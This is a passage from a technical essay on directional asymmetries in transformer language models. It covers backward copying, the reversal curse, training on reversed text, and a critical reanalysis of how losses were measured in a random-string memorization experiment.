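Reversing a string involves no such difficult calculation, and the program for left retrieval is almost identical to the one for right retrieval. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared two models that read text in opposite directions, whereas the copying gap appears within a single model that reads and writes from left to right.

### What a model trained on reversed text should copy

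Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that the training objective favors neither direction, because reversing all the training text produces the same learning problem with tokens and positions relabeled. If so, forward and backward models should learn equally well, but Papadopoulos and colleagues measured a small, consistent gap between them.

The mismatch arises because the proof reverses the causal mask along with the text. On K R Q, an ordinary model predicts R from K, and Q from K and R. If the text becomes Q R K and each position may read only the positions after it, the model still makes the same predictions. With the normal mask, a model on Q R K must instead predict R from Q, and K from Q and R. One set of predictions may be harder to learn than the other. A perfect model would have the same loss in both directions, so that part of the argument is correct.

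Even if the objective were fully symmetric, the copying gap could still exist. As with the repeated pair K R … K R, reversing a whole text keeps forward copies forward. It also keeps backward copies backward:

| Original text | Reversed text | Type of copy in both |
|---|---|---|
| K R Q M K R Q M | M Q R K M Q R K | forward |
| K R Q M M Q R K | K R Q M M Q R K | backward |

A model trained on reversed text would therefore see the same mixture of forward and backward copies as an ordinary model. It should develop strong induction heads and repeat a sequence most reliably in the order it reads it. If "New York City" occurred twice in the original, the model would read "City York New" and, at the second "City", predict "York". It would be good at predicting the word to the left in the original text, but it should still have difficulty reversing a sequence in its own prompt.

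Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't test copying, so this remains a prediction. If it is correct, the copying gap depends on the order the model reads text in, not the direction people write it in. The test wouldn't show whether the gap comes from a lack of practice or from a circuit that is harder to learn, because both explanations predict the same result.

The same reasoning suggests that one remedy for the reversal curse would do little for backward copying. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both its original and reversed order, keeping chosen phrases such as names intact. These models did much better on reversal tasks, presumably because they also had to predict A after seeing B. But reversing each text separately adds hardly any examples of a sequence followed by its own reversal.

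### Random strings with several correct answers

In *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) makes the stronger claim that causal transformers are intrinsically harder to train in one direction than the other. He trained GPT-2 Small from scratch to memorize 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings, drawn from 26 letters and ten digits.

In some versions, several inputs shared one output. The forward task was to give the output for an input, which has one correct answer. The inverse task was to give an input for an output. If five inputs share an output, even a perfect model can only assign each a probability of one fifth, so its loss can't fall below ln 5, or about 1.61. Sahasrabudhe subtracted this floor and compared the remaining excess loss:

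| Inputs per output | Task | Different answers to learn | Total loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | 40,000 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 1 | inverse | 40,000 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 5 | forward | 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | inverse | 40,000 | 3.68 | 2.07 |
| 8 | forward | 5,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | inverse | 40,000 | 3.65 | 1.57 |

With five inputs per output, the transformer's gap in excess loss was 1.16. The gap was 0.22 for a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention that processes all eight characters at once. Sahasrabudhe concludes that much of the transformer's gap comes from its left-to-right design.

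This result doesn't carry over to string reversal, because reversal is one-to-one. The inverse task also differs from reversal in that it only swaps which string goes in the prompt, and the model still writes its answer from left to right under the same causal mask. The equal losses with one input per output are no evidence about copying either, because both strings are random and swapping them gives the same kind of task.

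The number of different answers may explain much of the gap. All four tasks with 40,000 answers ended with a total loss between 3.60 and 3.68, regardless of direction. The two tasks with lower loss had far fewer answers, and each answer appeared five or eight times as often. A fairer comparison would use tasks with the same number of answers, each appearing equally often.

It is also unclear how the experiment measures loss. Sahasrabudhe's formula adds up the loss over all tokens in the answer, but the appendix describes the standard Hugging Face training setup, which averages it. The results fit an average better. A model that knew all 40,000 answers but not which one to choose would have a total loss of ln 40,000, or 10.6. A model trained by updating only a small set of added parameters ended with a loss of about 5 on the inverse tasks. If that were a total, the model would have learned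 a good deal about the pairs, yet Sahasrabudhe describes it as unable to fit them.

If the losses are averages, a loss of 3.60 indicates that the model had memorized little. It is probably only by coincidence that this is close to ln 36, or 3.58, the loss from guessing one of 36 characters at random. GPT-2's tokenizer can combine several characters into one token, which makes each token harder to guess. This would explain how the version with few trainable parameters could have a loss well above 3.58.

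Averaging would also make the subtracted floor too large, because ln 5 applies to the whole string. If an answer had six tokens, the correct floor would be 1.61 / 6, or about 0.27 per token, and the gap for five inputs per output would be about 2.5 instead of 1.16. For pretrained GPT-2, the gap would be about 1.4 instead of the reported 0.06, so the experiment wouldn't show that pretraining nearly removes the gap. Readers should be able to confirm from the published code whether the results use an averaged loss.

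The small gap in the multilayer perceptron doesn't show that the causal mask causes the large gap in the transformer, because the two networks differ in other ways. The perceptron trained with a learning rate ten times higher and made 50 passes through the data instead of 20. With one input per output, its loss was about 0.5, so it had memorized far more than the transformer. It also predicts all eight characters independently. With five possible strings, nearly every character is uncertain, so a floor of about ln 5 per character is roughly right for the perceptron, even if it is wrong for the transformer.

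### How the effects differ

The effects differ in where the model finds the information, how many answers are correct and what helps:

| Effect | Location of the information | Correct answers | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying gap | prompt | one | practice in backward copying, which carries over to new strings |
| Reversal curse | parameters | one in the celebrity tests | putting the fact in the prompt, or training the model to predict A from B |
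| Text prediction gap | parameters and context | often many, with different probabilities | no established remedy |
| Random-string gap | parameters | one forward, several inverse | unclear until the comparison is fairer |

The copying gap and the reversal curse both fit the idea that next-token training strengthens only the predictions it rewards. In the reversal curse, the model lacks an association between a particular A and B, while in backward copying it lacks a reliable procedure that works for any tokens. Testing GPT-2 on reversed facts before and after fine-tuning it on backward copying would show whether the two failures are more closely connected. If they are separate, as their mechanisms suggest, the model should get better at reversing strings but not at recalling reversed facts.
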